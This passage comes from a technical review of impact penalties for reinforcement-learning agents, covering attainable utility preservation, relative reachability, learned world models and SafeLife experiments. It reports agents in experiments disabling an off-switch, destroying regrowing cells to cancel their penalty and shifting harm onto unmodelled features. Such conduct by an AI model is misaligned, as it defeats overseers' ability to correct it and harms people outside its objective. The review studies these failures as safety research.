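where π chooses the action $a$ and the model supplies the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if all these updates come out the same. The models can disagree about everything else. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) counts it as a strength of the approach that a model can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

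The two-bit world has four states and three actions, which make 12 combinations. Each combination has three free probabilities for the next state (the fourth follows, since they sum to 1), so the model has 36 free numbers. If planning uses only functions of the task bit, value equivalence fixes 12 numbers, the chance that the task is done after each combination, and leaves 24 free. A model that gets those 12 right is value equivalent to the true model even if its vase never breaks or breaks at random. Adding a function that depends on the vase bit alone fixes 12 more numbers, the chance that the vase is intact after each combination. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models can only shrink as the sets of policies and functions grow, and that with enough of both only the true model remains.

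When a designer trains a model for a task and adds AUP afterwards, the training gives no assurance about the auxiliary Q-values unless it included functions that depend on the same things as those Q-values. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) concludes that a model trained to predict both an extra target and its own next representation can't merge observations that differ in that target or in how it will develop. A designer can therefore keep the vase in the model by training on a target that depends on it, but only if they think of the vase before training.

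MuZero, the DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and Atari games without knowing their rules, is the best-known model of this type. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes it, a representation function turns past observations into a latent state. A dynamics function predicts the next latent state and the reward for each action, and a prediction function estimates the value of each latent state and which moves look promising. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that MuZero is trained to predict only rewards, values and moves, not to reproduce observations. This probably leaves out little in Go, since nearly everything on the board affects who wins. It could leave out much more for a robot delivering a box in a house, because most of what is in the house doesn't affect the delivery.

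Bisimulation methods have a similar effect. They group states that give the same rewards and lead, with the same probabilities, to the same groups. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) builds on a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control, which trains a network to place such states close together. In the two-bit world, (1,0) and (1,1) earn the same rewards from then on, so an ideal bisimulation merges the broken vase with the whole one. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) notes that these representations suit one known reward and are less suitable when the later task is unknown or may change. Impact penalties fall under the second case, because designers add them largely to protect purposes they haven't specified.

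These models do represent side effects that later reduce the task reward. If water spilled from a broken vase would slow the robot's next delivery, the broken and intact vases lead to different rewards, so a bisimulation keeps the two states distinct. The models leave out damage that harms other people without affecting the task reward.

An alternative is a representation that keeps whatever the agent can control. This seems better suited to measuring impact, since the agent causes its side effects. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) warns that such a representation may miss things the agent can't control, even some that matter to the reward. A vase that nobody has knocked over during training also looks uncontrollable. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, tested a model that learns where to look partly by guessing which action the agent took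 between two consecutive video frames. They added an object that no action affected. Against an ordinary moving video background, the model kept the object's colour but almost nothing about its position. A readout explained at most 13 percent of the variation in position, compared with about 80 percent when the background changed at random.

The same model had trouble with delayed effects. When an action changed the object's shape one, two or four steps later, a readout's accuracy in identifying the shape fell from 99.9 percent to between 38 and 65 percent (guessing would give 25 percent). Pairing each action with the frames in which its effect appeared brought accuracy back above 99 percent. Zhang and colleagues could do this because they had set the delay themselves, but a designer worried about unforeseen side effects wouldn't know what delay to use.

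### Small objects in models that reconstruct images

Training a model to reproduce everything it observes encourages it to represent a vase, but how strongly depends on the vase's size. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) explains that the usual training losses weight all pixels equally, so neglecting a small but important part of the scene barely increases the loss. A vase that covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 image accounts for 0.4 percent of the pixels.

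Zhang and colleagues measured this in DreamerV3, a widely used world model that learns by reconstruction. They showed it a large shape and a small one against changing video backgrounds, then trained separate classifiers to read each object's properties from the latent representation. Even while the small object was in view, the classifier for its shape was right only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the model predicted ahead without seeing new frames, accuracy fell to chance. The representation did encode both objects' positions accurately, even though the positions were random and did not help prediction. A penalty computed from such a representation would probably increase if someone moved a small vase, but not if the vase broke where it stood.

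Clutter seems to be a large part of the cause. With a single shape in a fixed place and no background video, DreamerV3 kept every property perfectly over 15 predicted steps. With random positions and backgrounds, the accuracy of reading out a single object's shape fell to 69 percent when the object was first seen and 29 percent after 15 steps. StarWM, which reconstructs the attended regions separately from the rest, did much better with two objects and still identified the small one's shape about 92 percent of the time after 15 steps. Reconstruction can therefore preserve small objects if something else directs it to them.

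The evidence from large video models is thinner. In one example from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark for physical understanding, the video model Cosmos lost a small ball from its reconstruction while the ball was still visible. *IntPhys 2* suggests that the ball's size was the cause but calls this speculative, and the low frame rate and unfamiliar footage may have contributed.

### Out of sight, far away or too late

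Even before training begins, an agent's sensors limit what its model can represent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes side effects that an agent observes fully, partly or not at all, depending on its sensors and how it represents the state. It also distinguishes seeing a change from knowing that the change is bad. An agent may see the scratch it left on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. The agent doesn't need to know that a change is bad for an impact penalty to apply, because the penalty covers change in general, but it does need to see the change.

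Memory and inference can make up for some of what an agent doesn't see, for instance in SafeLife, where it sees only part of the level. The ideal is a belief state, which gives the probability of every possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. Kim restates a standard result that an exact belief state, together with correct models of the world, is enough to calculate optimal values for any reward defined on the hidden state. That includes auxiliary rewards. A robot that backs into a shelf and estimates a 30 percent chance that a vase behind it is broken can therefore penalize itself without turning round. But exact belief states are impractical outside small problems. Learned models approximate them with a running summary of the past, which may omit the vase if nothing in training favored including it.

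A penalty can also miss effects that are far away or late. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes rewards with the wrong scope, which measure the right thing over too small a domain. A penalty has the same fault if a cleaning robot pours solvent down a drain and its model ends at the drain. The penalty can still register a late effect if the model represents early signs of it. For example, a model that represents an open valve can give a low value to the last state of a rollout even though the tank is still full. But discounting shrinks late effects however good the model is. At γ = 0.97, a permanent loss that begins in 100 steps counts for less than 5 percent of the same loss now, and one that begins in 300 steps counts for about 0.01 percent.

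### Effects on what other people know

Even a complete physical description can leave out an important effect. A robot that moves the plates to another cupboard changes very little physically, but the next person to cook will look in the wrong place. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for unrequested changes to what agents know or believe. An AI system can create false beliefs or leave people ignorant of something they used to know. It can also do harm by creating true beliefs, for example by giving away a surprise party.

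Their experiment takes place in a small simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, then leaves before a human comes in. The human can't see inside closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. Klassen and colleagues gave the robot extra reward at the end of its task in proportion to $\mathbb{E}_V[V(h,s)]$, the return the human can expect from state $s$ after observing only $h$, averaged over the robot's distribution over the human's possible value functions. They compared this robot with one that had no extra reward and one whose extra reward assumed the human could see everything. The table gives the extra cost to the human.

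| Situation | No extra reward | Assumes the human sees everything | Uses what the human has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Human can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| Floor is wet and the robot's path crosses the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Open cupboard would reveal expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

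The wet floor is the most informative example for impact penalties. One robot has a perfect physical model and takes the human's interests into account, but it knocks over the sign because it assumes the human can see everything, including the wet floor. The robot that accounts for what the human actually observes goes around the sign, even though this reduces its own reward by 2.

Another reason penalties on the agent's own abilities would do badly here is that the robot knows where it put the dishes and can put them back, so moving them barely changes what it can reach or achieve. Klassen and colleagues built on a method that uses other agents' value functions because relative reachability and AUP measure only the acting agent's abilities. Their demonstration is small, and they wrote the possible human policies by hand. Their reward also penalizes deception only if the resulting false belief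 lowers the human's expected return.

### Does a partial penalty push harm elsewhere?

So far, the unrepresented harm has happened because nothing discouraged it. Some people make the stronger claim that penalizing changes to the represented features drives harm into the others. Suppose a robot needs 4 units of water and can draw on two tanks that hold 5 units each. Its model has a variable for one tank but represents the other only as a pipe. Without a penalty, the robot takes 2 units from each tank. With a penalty on changes to the tank it represents, it takes all 4 from the other. If people's benefit from each tank is the square root of its contents, their total benefit starts at 4.47. It falls to 3.46 without the penalty and to 3.24 with it.

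Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this sort in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of, with limited resources, so that past some point increasing one attribute requires reducing another. The robot's goal covers only some of the attributes. If its optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could still score higher by slightly lowering a missing attribute and using the freed resources to raise one in its goal.

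Their theorem concerns goals whose value rises with every attribute they cover, while an impact penalty discourages changes in either direction. The same step is still valid if more of some represented attribute keeps raising the reward after the penalty, as it might for a factory paid for each unit it makes. It fails for a robot with one box to deliver, which has no use for extra resources once the box has arrived. It also fails if the missing attribute doesn't compete with the task for anything.

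In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people's utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first, which they call compactness, is roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Take a world with happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, both at least 0, where utility is $x + y$ and resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A robot that maximizes only happiness ends near $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$. If the world started at (3,3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2,2), utility rises from 4 to 4.25 even though compactness holds, because beauty could fall by only 2. Compactness is also too strong because it rules out every utility function with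 a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can do harm under those too.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some feature missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they were, though the result doesn't establish how soon. This is a more useful test for an impact penalty. A single vase missing from the agent's model probably doesn't meet the condition, since a house with a broken vase and a finished job may be better than the house was before. The safety of the people in the house would meet it. The stronger claim is therefore true only of some systems, and it is most plausible for an agent that keeps optimizing an open-ended task when important things are missing from its model.

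Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result in favour of impact penalties. If the robot keeps every attribute missing from its goal at its starting value, and the goal correctly describes what people want given those values, any gain in the goal is also a gain for people. They admit that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is hard, and Neth adds that nobody may be able to measure some of them. An agent with a learned model can deliberately hold constant only the attributes its model represents, so the result doesn't cover the problem of attributes the model leaves out.

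### When a large effect gives itself away

Defenders of impact penalties can reply that a large effect rarely changes only the things a model ignores. A fire that destroys a vase missing from the model will probably destroy the robot's charger too. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an essay about how people judge impact, goes further and argues that if humans are important enough to affect an agent's plans, a useful agent will give them weight in its representation, which gives designers a useful impact measure "for free".

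The reply holds if the effect changes something the model represents before the horizon and the model has learned to predict that change. Suppose a robot's model has no variable for the basement, but leaving a certain valve open floods the basement and cuts the power. If the power failed whenever the robot left the valve open during training, the model can predict the power failure, and penalising that failure also discourages the flood. If the robot never left the valve open in training, the model has no basis for predicting the failure. The reply is therefore more plausible for large, familiar accidents that interfere with the agent's own task, and for effects that would change many represented variables.

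The commenter's argument is weaker for an agent that searches through many plans. If 90 of 100 destructive plans also disturb something represented, the penalty discourages those 90 but not the other 10, which appear harmless. Neth similarly argues that when a proxy merely correlates with what people value, the correlation may disappear under optimization. The argument also covers less than it seems to, because a model can track where people are and what they are about to do, which affects the agent's plans, without tracking whether they are well or what they believe.

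### Should the penalty depend on the description?

Researchers have asked that an impact measure give roughly the same value however the agent represents the world, as long as its actions and their results are the same. No penalty computed from a learned model can literally meet this requirement, because a model that treats everything as a single state gives every action a penalty of zero. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* rules out single-state descriptions as ridiculous and accepts any other description that can represent what the person judging the impact cares about.

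Some measures fail even among descriptions that pass this test. In the four-state example with the robot at A or B, breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 0.5. If the model instead distinguishes nine arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can sweep them from any arrangement into any other, there are 20 states, 18 of them with a broken vase. Breaking the vase still makes only the two whole-vase states unreachable, so the penalty falls to 0.1 for the same damage.

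AUP handles this example better. A Q-value depends on the rewards and on what happens in the world, so the extra arrangements don't change it as long as the auxiliary rewards don't depend on them. The penalty again depends on the model's representation if designers define the auxiliary rewards on its latent states. If the encoder omits the vase, none of those rewards can measure its loss.

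## Choosing the auxiliary goals

The robot can receive no penalty for breaking the vase even if its model includes the vase and predicts perfectly what happens to it. AUP adds up changes in the auxiliary values, so an effect that changes none of them adds no penalty. In the robot example, we set γ = 0.9 and count each value from the state the action leads to.

| State after the action | Value of "vase whole" | Value of "robot at B" |
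|---|---|---|
| At A, vase whole (did nothing) | 10 | 9 |
| At B, vase whole (took the detour) | 10 | 10 |
| At B, vase broken (went straight) | 0 | 10 |

If the designer supplies only the reward for being at B, both routes change its value by 1 and get the same penalty. The straight route earns 1 more on the task, so no λ makes the robot prefer the detour. If the designer supplies only the vase reward, the detour gets no penalty and the straight route gets a penalty of 10.

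Even an auxiliary goal that involves vases may add almost no penalty for breaking one, because a side effect counts only if it changes the best the agent could do at that goal. Suppose the room has two vases and the goal is to put flowers in either one. Breaking one barely changes the goal's value if the other is about as close.

Krakovna and colleagues put relative reachability and AUP into one family:

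$$d(s;b) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(b) - V_x(s)\big)$$

Here $x$ runs over a set of goals, $V_x$ measures how well the agent could pursue goal $x$ from a state, $w_x$ is the goal's weight, and $f$ counts either losses only or changes in both directions. The designer has to choose the goals and their weights.

### Reaching every state

Relative reachability makes every state a goal. The advantage is that every irreversible change the state description includes adds to the penalty, because if the agent can't get back to the baseline state, that state alone adds at least $1/|S|$. But in a world with a million states, this guaranteed amount is only a millionth.

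Reachability is also impractical to learn, because the agent needs a value for every pair of states, or 10,000 values for 100 states and a trillion for a million. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states, which brings back the problem of choosing goals.

The measure also uses only time to score how hard a state is to reach. Something the agent could restore in one step counts as almost fully preserved, even if restoring it would mean losing a lot of reward. The measure also gives equal weight to states that people value very differently. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

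### Random rewards

AUP can work with far fewer goals. In their first experiments, Turner and colleagues made each auxiliary reward by giving every state of a gridworld a random number between 0 and 1, and by default they used 30 such rewards. With five actions, that takes 150 Q-values per state. Relative reachability needs fewer numbers in a world of under 150 states, but its total grows with the square of the number of states, while AUP's grows linearly.

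Even random goals can detect that a robot has broken a vase. Suppose the robot can move freely between states and stay in any of them, but can't mend the vase, which is whole in half of the states. For a random reward function, the best plan is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. Breaking the vase puts that state out of reach half the time, so one random reward function has a 1/2 chance of missing the breakage, and five have only about a 3 percent chance of all missing it.

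However, the loss becomes very small when there are many states. The highest of $N$ random numbers between 0 and 1 averages $N/(N+1)$. With 16 states, breaking the vase lowers the best reward per step from 0.94 to 0.89 on average, which at a discount of 0.996 is a loss of 13 in value, out of a possible 250. With 1,024 states the loss is only 0.24, because there is nearly always another state almost as good. Errors in learned Q-values could easily hide a difference that small. The loss would probably shrink more slowly in a real environment, where nearby states matter more than distant ones, but errors could still hide it.

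Learning the values also gets harder. The blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation* points out that a level of SafeLife probably has millions of states, any of which could be the best one for a given random reward. An agent would need an unrealistic amount of experience to find it. For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues instead took the auxiliary reward from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the agent's observations. This reward is easier to learn, but it can depend only on what the compression keeps.

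### What the gridworlds tested

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small levels, each built around one side effect. In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner. In Damage, the shortest path runs into a pacing human. Correction is the off-switch level, and Offset has the vase on the conveyor belt. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a human and the agent should leave it alone. The agent got a reward of 1 for completing the task, and the researchers deducted 2 from a hidden score if it caused the side effect. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps.

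The experiment compared seven agents. The standard agent and model-free AUP learned by Q-learning alone, and the other five planned nine steps ahead with perfect models. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome on each level.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
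| Model-free AUP | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Changing one part of AUP at a time produced the expected failures. The agent stopped the pallet when the baseline was the starting state, put the rescued vase back on the belt when the baseline was inaction, and disabled the off-switch when the penalty counted only losses.

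The comparison with relative reachability is weak evidence about which auxiliary goals to choose, because that agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and either choice alone was enough to make AUP fail a level. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five levels with their baseline and absolute differences. Krakovna and colleagues tried each measure with each baseline, and their results support this view. With stepwise inaction, relative reachability and AUP both did well on the levels with a box, a vase and a sushi dish. A penalty based only on getting back to the baseline state failed the box level with every baseline. So one goal of that kind is too few, but the results on these levels hardly distinguish between random rewards and a goal for every state.

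Turner and colleagues also varied the settings of model-free AUP. At low discount factors, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent incurred a large penalty just by moving around. As the discount factor approached 1, the values took more experience to learn. On the Options level, the agent performed best with a discount factor of about 0.996. Reducing the number of auxiliary rewards also hurt performance most on this level, where the agent needed about five to perform well.

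They take this small number as evidence that one change tends to affect the values of many goals together. Otherwise, they argue, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". The small size of the test worlds weakens this evidence. A crate stuck in a corner rules out a large share of the states in a small world, so five random rewards would usually be enough. Correction has only about 19 states, according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*. In worlds of this size, an agent can use tabular learning, storing a separate value for every state and action and trying nearly all of them, so the results don't show how many rewards an agent needs when it has to generalize.

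### Possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason for caring about side effects at all: people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If the robot breaks the vase, it can't later put flowers in it. They add a reward for being able to complete an unknown next task. In a deterministic world it is proportional to

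$$\sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal state from $s$. They make every state an equally likely goal.

On its own, this reward encourages the agent to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two states, in which the world moves from the first to the second by default and can't go back. Either state could be the next goal, and both are achievable from the first, so the agent prefers to keep the world there. With γ at 0.99, it lets the change happen only if the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

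"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have finished it, so the step count used for task $i$ is the larger of $N_i(s)$, counted from the real agent's state, and $N_i(b)$, counted from the reference agent's. A task that would have become impossible anyway earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi from the customer. In a deterministic world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, because the credit lost on each task is $\max(\gamma^{N_i(b)} - \gamma^{N_i(s)},\, 0)$. The proof that the agent won't interfere also covers only deterministic worlds. Krakovna illustrates the difficulty in stochastic worlds with a human who has a 10 percent chance of coming in to eat the sushi. The agent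 should compare its behaviour with what would have happened on this occasion, not with an average over both possibilities.

The experiments used an exact version of the method and a version in which a neural network estimated how reachable each goal was. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode (interferences for the sushi level). In the last two levels, boxes stood between the agent and the coins it had to collect.

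| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method performed perfectly wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The learned version prevented 88 percent of the side effects in the vase level but only 65 percent with three boxes. Its network trained on goals drawn from stored states the agent had already encountered, so it learned about a possible future only if the agent had encountered something similar.

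A designer who knows roughly what the later tasks will be can do better than a uniform guess. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that sorts blocks and estimates how much work each plan will add to later jobs. In one example, a short-sighted planner moves a white block out of the way into the blue region, then has to move it again when the next job needs that space. The anticipatory planner puts it straight into the white region, which takes slightly more work at first. But this approach protects only what the expected tasks require.

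### Goals chosen by hand

For larger worlds, Turner and colleagues suggest auxiliary goals that are somewhat related to the task. A company might train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the three Q-functions. When the agent is later given a more ambitious task, a penalty based on those functions discourages it from breaking vases, making messes or damaging the equipment. The designer doesn't have to list the ways a vase can break, because the Q-function for handling vases reflects anything that makes that work harder.

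Goals chosen by the designer probably take the least training to learn well, because there are few of them and the training gives the agent experience with the objects that matter. But a designer who never thought of the wiring won't include a goal that depends on it, which is the problem impact penalties were meant to avoid. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers can misspecify these value functions just as they can misspecify the task reward. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the auxiliary Q-functions and have outside evaluators score each action instead.

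### What reversibility guarantees

Turner and colleagues proved a bound of $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ for changes the agent can undo in $k$ steps, and it holds for any auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. From the state before or after the change, the agent can reach the other in $k$ steps and continue from there. At worst it earns nothing on the way, so each state is worth at least $\gamma^k$ times as much as the other. Since no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, the two values differ by at most the bound.

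At a discount of 0.996, a change that takes five steps to undo can alter any value by at most 5, out of a possible 250. This is why AUP lets an agent move crates and put them back. It also means an agent that can quickly return to where it started has lost little of its ability to pursue any goal, including the one its designers wanted but failed to write down. But an irreversible change can have a huge effect on some goals and none on those in the auxiliary set.

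The bound applies to the true dynamics and optimal values, and an agent with a learned model has neither. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot can restore a broken vase in five steps, the penalty it calculates for the breakage can't exceed about 5 per auxiliary reward, while the real loss may be close to 250. The bound also assumes that the agent is certain to get back to its earlier state. If a one-step reversal has a 1 percent chance of failing permanently, the limit rises from 1 to about 3.5. Finally, the bound requires the agent to return to exactly the same state, which is impossible if the state description includes a running clock.

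### Can impact be measured without human values?

Random rewards contain no information about what people want. Turner and colleagues hope that this doesn't matter, because goals that seem unrelated often depend on the same things. For example, going hiking makes it harder to get to the airport quickly. Similarly, breaking factory equipment hampers every plan that uses it, probably including the one the designers wanted.

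Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested this with 1,000 random goals that the agents had never seen. They let an AUP agent and an ordinary agent act for ten steps, then scored each agent on each goal by adding the reward it had already earned to the reward it could still earn from where it had ended up. In Options, the AUP agent did better on 78 percent of the goals. In Damage, it did better on only 49 percent, and the median difference was almost zero. They don't know why the two levels differ. Perhaps the agent has little control over where the human walks, so removing the human takes away few of its options.

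Yet in both levels AUP did far better than the ordinary agent on the goal that mattered, which rewarded reaching the target and deducted points for the side effect. It did only slightly worse on the exact opposite of that goal. So in Damage the penalty protected the human even though hitting the human made little difference to a typical random goal. This supports the method but undermines the explanation that a harmful act is bad for most goals.

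Lindner and colleagues think a penalty needs some notion of value, which is missing when their example chemical plant is penalized for the mass of its waste. They say this penalty would also discourage the plant from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so. AUP measures only the effect on the plans of the agent running the plant. A defender of AUP can reply that mass is a crude measure, and that poison in a river ruins more plans than oxygen in the air, but AUP doesn't penalize the poison if the agent can produce chemicals just as well beside a dead river and none of its auxiliary rewards depends on the river.

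A 2021 addition to *Attainable Utility Preservation* acknowledges that a robot's side effects on nearby objects tend to affect its own auxiliary values, but side effects on the other side of the world may not. The hope that goals rise and fall together is therefore more reasonable for a robot in a room than for software whose actions mainly affect other people.

Krakovna, who developed relative reachability, said on the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, and credited the point to the researcher Rohin Shah. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but they may if it is some special kind. The spill is equally hard to undo in both cases, so a penalty based on reversibility alone treats them alike. Krakovna was not sure how much she liked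 the example, but like the chemical plant, it involves two changes of similar size, only one of which people care about.

The theory supports her. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli consider an agent that has a fixed chance $p$ at each step of learning what its designers really want. Until then, they prove, it does best by maximizing

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V_R(s)]$$

with a discount of $(1-p)\gamma$. The second term is the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals, much as in AUP, but the average runs over the goals the designers might turn out to have. Drawing rewards uniformly at random amounts to a guess that people are as likely to want one arrangement of the world as any other. They admit that the right distribution is hard to specify, and hope that existing methods are not too sensitive to it.

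Krakovna would bring in human preferences through the weights on the goals or through the features the model uses to describe the world. She acknowledged the objection that if designers have to teach an agent what people value anyway, a separate impact penalty may save them no work. She tentatively answered that a separate penalty would still make the reward function easier to interpret. It is also practical, because a designer doesn't need a full account of human values to know that toxicity matters more than mass. One auxiliary reward that depends on the river would make the plant's penalty respond to the poison, provided the plant's model can predict where the poison goes.

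## Experiments with learned impact penalties

Outside small gridworlds, an agent has to use a neural network to estimate its auxiliary values from a small sample of the situations it might meet. Only a few experiments have tested impact penalties under those conditions, and the most ambitious use a game called SafeLife.

### SafeLife and its side-effect score

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases its test on Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living square with fewer than two or more than three dies, and the rest stay as they are. The agent walks around the grid and can create or remove a living cell next to it. In creation levels it earns three points for each cell it adds to a blue target area, and in removal levels it earns one point for each red cell it clears. Green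 cells are worth no points. They often form fragile patterns, and disturbing one cell can make a whole pattern collapse some steps later. Some levels also have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

The side-effect score compares the end of an episode with the inaction baseline. Spawners make the board's future partly random, so Wainwright and Eckersley continue the game for 1,000 steps from both situations and average how often each kind of cell occupies each square. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two averages, which is the smallest total change needed to rearrange one into the other. Moving a cell $n$ squares counts as $\tanh(n/5)$, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1, so destroying a two-by-two block of green cells adds about 4 to the score.

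Computing this score requires a copy of the game with its true rules, which the agent doesn't get. Wainwright and Eckersley also reserve the score for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to avoid only the particular effects it measures. They would consider it cheating to penalize an agent for touching green cells but not yellow ones.

### A penalty that needs no predictions

Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, and these agents caused many side effects. They then added a very simple penalty. The agent loses λ in reward for every cell that changes from its starting state, and regains λ if it restores the cell. They chose this penalty partly because it requires no simulation. It uses no world model, so its failures come from the starting-state baseline rather than from model errors.

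On levels without spawners, the penalty helped a little. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, disturbance of green cells in removal levels fell from 27 to 19 percent of the possible maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 76 to 70 percent. In creation levels, disturbance fell from 35 to 21 percent and the share completed from 48 to 42 percent. Higher weights reduced disturbance further, mainly because the agents did much less.

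Removal levels with spawners went badly wrong:

| λ | Share of task completed | Steps taken | Green disturbance | Yellow disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The yellow score is about 0.1 even if nobody touches a yellow cell, because two samples of a random process never match exactly. This means the agent without a penalty left the yellow patterns alone, while the agent with λ = 0.5 wiped out nearly all of them. The penalty counted every new yellow cell as a departure from the starting state, and clearing the cell reversed that penalty. The penalized agent completed almost as much of its task as the agent without a penalty but used over seven times as many steps. In creation levels with spawners, the yellow score stayed near 0.1 until λ reached 1.5, when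 it rose to 0.27 and the agent did almost none of the task.

In the green column alone, λ = 1 appears to have made the agent much safer. The 2020 AUP experiment scored only green cells.

In a third kind of level, the agent only has to walk to the exit, past fragile green patterns and yellow ones that grow back. A small penalty of λ = 0.1 cut the share of levels it finished from 64 to 6.7 percent without reducing the disturbance to the green patterns.

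### AUP with learned values

Turner and colleagues replaced the count of changed cells with an AUP penalty that the agent learns. The designers supply no auxiliary goal. Training takes 5 million steps over three stages.

For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random in eight levels, spending 12,500 steps in each, and stores the images it sees. An autoencoder then learns to compress each image into a single number from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. This number has no intended meaning, but it serves as the auxiliary reward.

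For the next million steps, Turner and colleagues train a Q-network to predict how much of this reward the agent can collect after each action, using experience from the agent pursuing the reward. They then freeze the network.

The agent trains on the real task for the remaining 3.9 million steps. Its penalty is λ times the change in this one auxiliary value, and λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. Starting with a low λ lets the agent learn the task before side effects are heavily penalized. If the penalty is too strong too early, the agent learns to do nothing.

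The frozen Q-network is the only world model in this penalty. Unlike the planning agents in the gridworlds, this agent does not simulate futures, so the penalty can reflect the slow collapse of a green pattern only if the network has learned to predict it. The network also learned from an agent that was maximizing the encoder's output, but the penalty applies it to an agent with a different task. If that task leads to states the first agent rarely visited, any error in the network's estimates there will persist for the rest of training.

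### Results on four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with plain PPO and with agents trained using two other penalties. One was a state-change penalty like the one in the original SafeLife experiments. The other was AUP with a cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture of the level. They generally used four sets of eight levels per task and trained each agent several times on each set.

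| Task | Side effects of AUP, relative to PPO | Reward of AUP | AUP with random pixel weights | State-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, easy | 27.8% | above PPO | less reward and more side effects than AUP | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Removal, easy | about 75% | about equal to PPO | same as PPO on both | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Creation, more green cells | 63% | below PPO | slightly worse than AUP on both | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
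| Creation with spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO | 52% of PPO's side effects, reward like AUP | usually no reward at all |

The state-change penalty protected green cells better than AUP on two of the three tasks without spawners. Nothing moves by itself in those levels, so the agent causes every change from the starting state, and counting those changes gives a result close to the true side-effect score. The penalty reduced the agent's reward because it penalized moves the agent could undo, such as shifting a crate, as heavily as moves it couldn't.

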